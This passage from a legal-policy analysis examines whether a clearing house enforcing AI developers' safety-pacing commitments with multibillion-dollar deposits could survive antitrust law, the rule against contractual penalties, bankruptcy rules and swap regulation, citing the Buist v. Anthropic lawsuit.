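Exchanges also fine their members, and courts accept many of those fines, so the purpose of the forfeit would matter a great deal. A $4 billion forfeit for locking out evaluators protects an inspection, while the same forfeit for an early release punishes a company for giving customers a product sooner. But without a penalty, developers are least likely to keep a promise to delay a release. Sending the forfeits to an outside fund would help somewhat, because the rivals would not profit from policing one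 another.

If rival developers ask cloud companies to cut off an expelled developer, they may also be organising an illegal boycott. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for making its members disconnect their private wires to two Texas dealers without explanation or a hearing. A clearing house would need to give the developer an explanation and a hearing, and even then the cut-off might be unlawful.

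### Buist v. Anthropic

Four paying AI subscribers have already sued over the developers' talk of slowing down. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September 2026. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country (Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). They argue that the four companies agreed to improve their models more slowly than they would have under competition, which leaves subscribers with a worse product for their money (Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)).

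The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed a few days later that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They use Amodei's statement that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They trace the coordination to the employees' statement in July, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

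The plaintiffs suing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google over an alleged AI slowdown want an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they prove). They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for regulation. No court had certified the proposed class as of 3 October (Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

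The case looks weak on the facts so far. Agreeing with an essay is not the same as agreeing to do what it recommends, although the Supreme Court held in 1939 that competitors can form a conspiracy by going along with a plan they know the others have received. Lehane's remark is probably more useful to the plaintiffs, but it does not specify what the companies were working on. The subscribers would also have to show that they suffered a loss, and METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before will not help them.

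With a clearing house, the plaintiffs could produce the signed contract as proof of the agreement and would only need to prove their loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 million people each pay $240 a year and a court decides that the delay made their subscriptions worth 10% less. They lose $1.2 billion a year, and treble damages for one year come to $3.6 billion, nearly as much as one developer's deposit. American law generally lets plaintiffs collect the whole sum from any one defendant, and that defendant can't make the others contribute. An honest developer might therefore fear the damages for keeping its promise almost as much as losing its deposit for breaking it.

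### The request for an exemption

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators had already tried to add an exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). A clearing house would need something closer to the broad exemption, because a waiver for safety conversations wouldn't allow it to fine a company $4 billion.

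Judging by Law360's headline, the Trump administration thinks the companies want to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He said the regulation would create barriers to entry that protect the incumbents (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). This was his personal opinion, but it is a serious objection to a clearing house, because almost no start-up could pay the deposit. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

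Others, including Altman, think the developers do not need to wait for an exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts asked in November by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One mentioned the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

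In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so he may be more open to new guidelines than to an exemption. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into the subject, according to Felstead. Developers can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*, in which the department says whether it intends to sue. Neither guidelines nor a letter would bind the courts or stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*. Either might be enough for joint testing, where the legal risk is low anyway, but would be poor protection for a contract to delay products.

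Congress could do more. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, which would cut the $3.6 billion in the example to $1.2 billion. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. In his March article, Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, for a limited time and subject to review. He also suggests an exemption for sharing findings, modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats.

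The most reliable solution would be a law requiring the developers to stop at a given level of ability, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the least likely solution in the near term. It would also leave the clearing house with less to do, since the government could punish a breach itself.

### European competition law

The wording of European Union law is stricter, since Article 101 of the EU's main treaty names agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel.

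But Article 101 also allows an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to let washing machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models, partly because this would benefit the environment. This is a better precedent for the specimen contract than anything in American law, because the Commission accepted a limit on what companies could sell and counted a benefit to people who weren't buying the machines. The developers would have to show that a milder restriction couldn't achieve the same safety, and it is an open question whether a $4 billion forfeit would pass that test. Even if the Commission permitted the contract, that would not be a defence in California.

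### When a forfeit becomes a penalty

Even if competition law permits the agreement, the clearing house still has to collect. American contract law aims to compensate the victim of a breach rather than punish the offender. The parties may fix the compensation in advance, as *liquidated damages*, if the sum is reasonable given the likely or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. A sum far above the loss is a *penalty*, and courts usually won't enforce it. State laws differ. California, for example, presumes that such a clause between businesses is valid unless the party resisting it shows that it was unreasonable when the parties signed.

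The specimen's original payment of $100 million per rival might pass this test, because nobody could prove exactly how much a competitor's head start had cost. The deposit calculated to deter a breach is harder to defend. Suppose a breach earns A $2 billion and costs its rivals the same amount.

| Chance of forfeiture after a breach | Chance of wrongful forfeiture | Deposit needed to deter | Multiple of the rivals' loss |
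|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $2 billion | 1 |
| 60% | 10% | $4 billion | 2 |
| 20% | 10% | $20 billion | 10 |

The deposit exceeds the loss from a single breach because it has to make up for undetected breaches, whereas a court compensates only for the breach in the case before it. The less reliable the evaluators are, the larger the deposit must be, and the more it looks like a penalty.

Doubt about enforcement also weakens the deterrent. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that a court will reduce any forfeit to its rivals' $2 billion loss. A $4 billion forfeit then costs A $3 billion on average, which deters breaches worth up to $1.5 billion instead of $2 billion. To restore the original deterrent, the contract would have to set the forfeit at $6 billion, which would be even easier to challenge in court.

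The developers could try several ways around this.

- They could charge A for each day it used the model, based on an economist's estimate of the daily loss. A court would probably accept this, but it only compensates.
- They could make a public body a party to the contract, so that its losses count too. If a breach raised the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 12%, the expected public loss would be $1 billion. Together with the rivals' loss, that would justify about $3 billion, if the public body could claim for harm to the public at all.
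- They could turn the forfeit into a lost reward. Each member would pay a large fee and earn it back by passing inspections. Judges tend to look at what a clause does rather than what the contract calls it, so this might fail.
- They could agree to arbitration. American courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's award for a mistake of law, so this may be the best private option.

A bank guarantee would only change who holds the money during the dispute. The bank would pay the clearing house at once, and A would have to sue to get the money back.

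The developers might also choose another country's law. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a sum is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest in having the contract kept. In a case decided at the same time, it upheld an £85 parking charge whose main purpose was to deter drivers from overstaying. Developers could plausibly argue that they have a legitimate interest in preventing one another's accidents. Nobody has tested the argument with a sum as large as $4 billion.

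The rule against penalties applies to contracts, so it would not affect fines imposed under a statute. This is an advantage of the compulsory self-regulatory body that Thomas proposes.

None of the private arrangements would make a contract enforceable if it broke competition law. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a company sued for breaking a promise may defend itself by showing that the promise was illegal under the antitrust laws. Developer A could therefore sign the specimen contract, breach it, and then argue that the contract was illegal. Arbitration would not remove this risk, because a court could still refuse to enforce the award.

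### If a developer goes bankrupt

As soon as a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, an *automatic stay* normally stops creditors from seizing its property or setting off what they owe it against what it owes them. A contract usually can't treat the bankruptcy itself as a default. The court can also reverse certain payments the company made to creditors in the 90 days before it filed.

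Clearing would hardly work under the usual bankruptcy rules, so Congress has exempted swaps, futures and several other financial contracts from most of them. The holder of such a contract can end it, net the debts and sell the collateral immediately. British law gives clearing houses similar protection.

Without the exemption, the clearing house would probably still have a good claim to a cash deposit that A had properly pledged a year before filing for bankruptcy. But it would need the court's permission to take the money, which could take months. If A had paid a $1 billion margin call 30 days before filing, that payment would be less secure, because other creditors could argue that it gave the clearing house an unfair advantage over them. The clearing house would most want margin when A was in financial trouble, but payments made then would be the least secure.

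Novation would help with netting. A bankrupt company's creditor can normally set off only debts between the same two parties, so if A went bankrupt, B couldn't use what A owes C to reduce its own debt to A. If everyone's contract is with the clearing house, all of A's claims and debts are with the clearing house too.

The safety promise might not survive A's bankruptcy. A bankrupt company can usually reject a contract that both sides still have to perform, leaving the other side with a claim for money. It can also sell its assets, and a company that bought A's models might owe the clearing house nothing because it had not signed the specimen contract. The contract could require A to give the clearing house a right to block such a sale, but a bankruptcy judge who wanted the highest price for the creditors might not honour that right.

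### Would the contract be a swap?

The exemption and the registration rules both depend on what kind of contract the clearing house handles. The Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures and most swaps, defines a swap broadly enough to include a contract for a payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Read literally, this covers a contract to pay $100 million if A uses a model without safeguards.

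The definition of a swap would also cover a builder's promise to pay for finishing a house late, so regulators have said that ordinary commercial agreements are not swaps. They consider whether companies signed the contract for an independent business purpose, whether anyone trades it, and whether the payment is separable from the rest of the agreement. The specimen's payment only enforces the promise, and nobody could sell it. The specimen is probably not a swap, but central clearing makes it look more like one, and no regulator or court has decided a similar case.

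An *event contract* pays out depending on whether something happens, as in a prediction market. The tradeable contract that would pay $100 if a tribunal found A in breach fits this description much better. It would probably fall under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the Commodity Exchange Act. An exchange may not list a contract that is easy to manipulate, and A's rivals could try to influence the tribunal. The limits of the category are also disputed. In 2025 federal judges in New Jersey and Nevada disagreed on whether federal law covered contracts on sports results.

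| | If the specimen is a swap | If it is an ordinary contract |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The clearing house must register with the CFTC or get an exemption | Not required by the swaps laws |
| Bankruptcy of a member | The exemption might apply | The automatic stay probably applies |
| Other regulators | Mostly federal | Possibly state insurance, banking or escrow regulators |

Even a contract that counts as a swap for the CFTC might not get the bankruptcy exemption, because the Bankruptcy Code has its own definition. That definition lists specific kinds, such as interest-rate and weather swaps, and also covers similar contracts that people regularly deal in on derivatives markets. A contract that five developers sign once a year and never trade would be hard to fit under that definition.

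As an ordinary contract, the specimen would fall outside federal clearing rules but might be subject to state regulation. States license companies that sell surety bonds, which guarantee someone else's performance, and a body that takes a fee to pay B when A defaults is doing something similar. It is unsettled whether states would treat a clearing house's guarantee the same way. The developers could avoid much of this by dropping the guarantee and keeping the deposits in a trust at a bank, but they would then have an escrow account rather than a clearing house.

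A body that clears contracts outside the mandatory rules can also register voluntarily under the Commodity Exchange Act. Registration might bring the specimen under a separate federal law that protects netting at registered clearing houses, though nobody seems to have tried this with anything like a safety promise. Registration would not exempt the body from antitrust law. The Act forbids a registered clearing house to adopt rules that unreasonably restrain trade, unless they are necessary or appropriate for the Act's purposes, which do not include slowing down AI.
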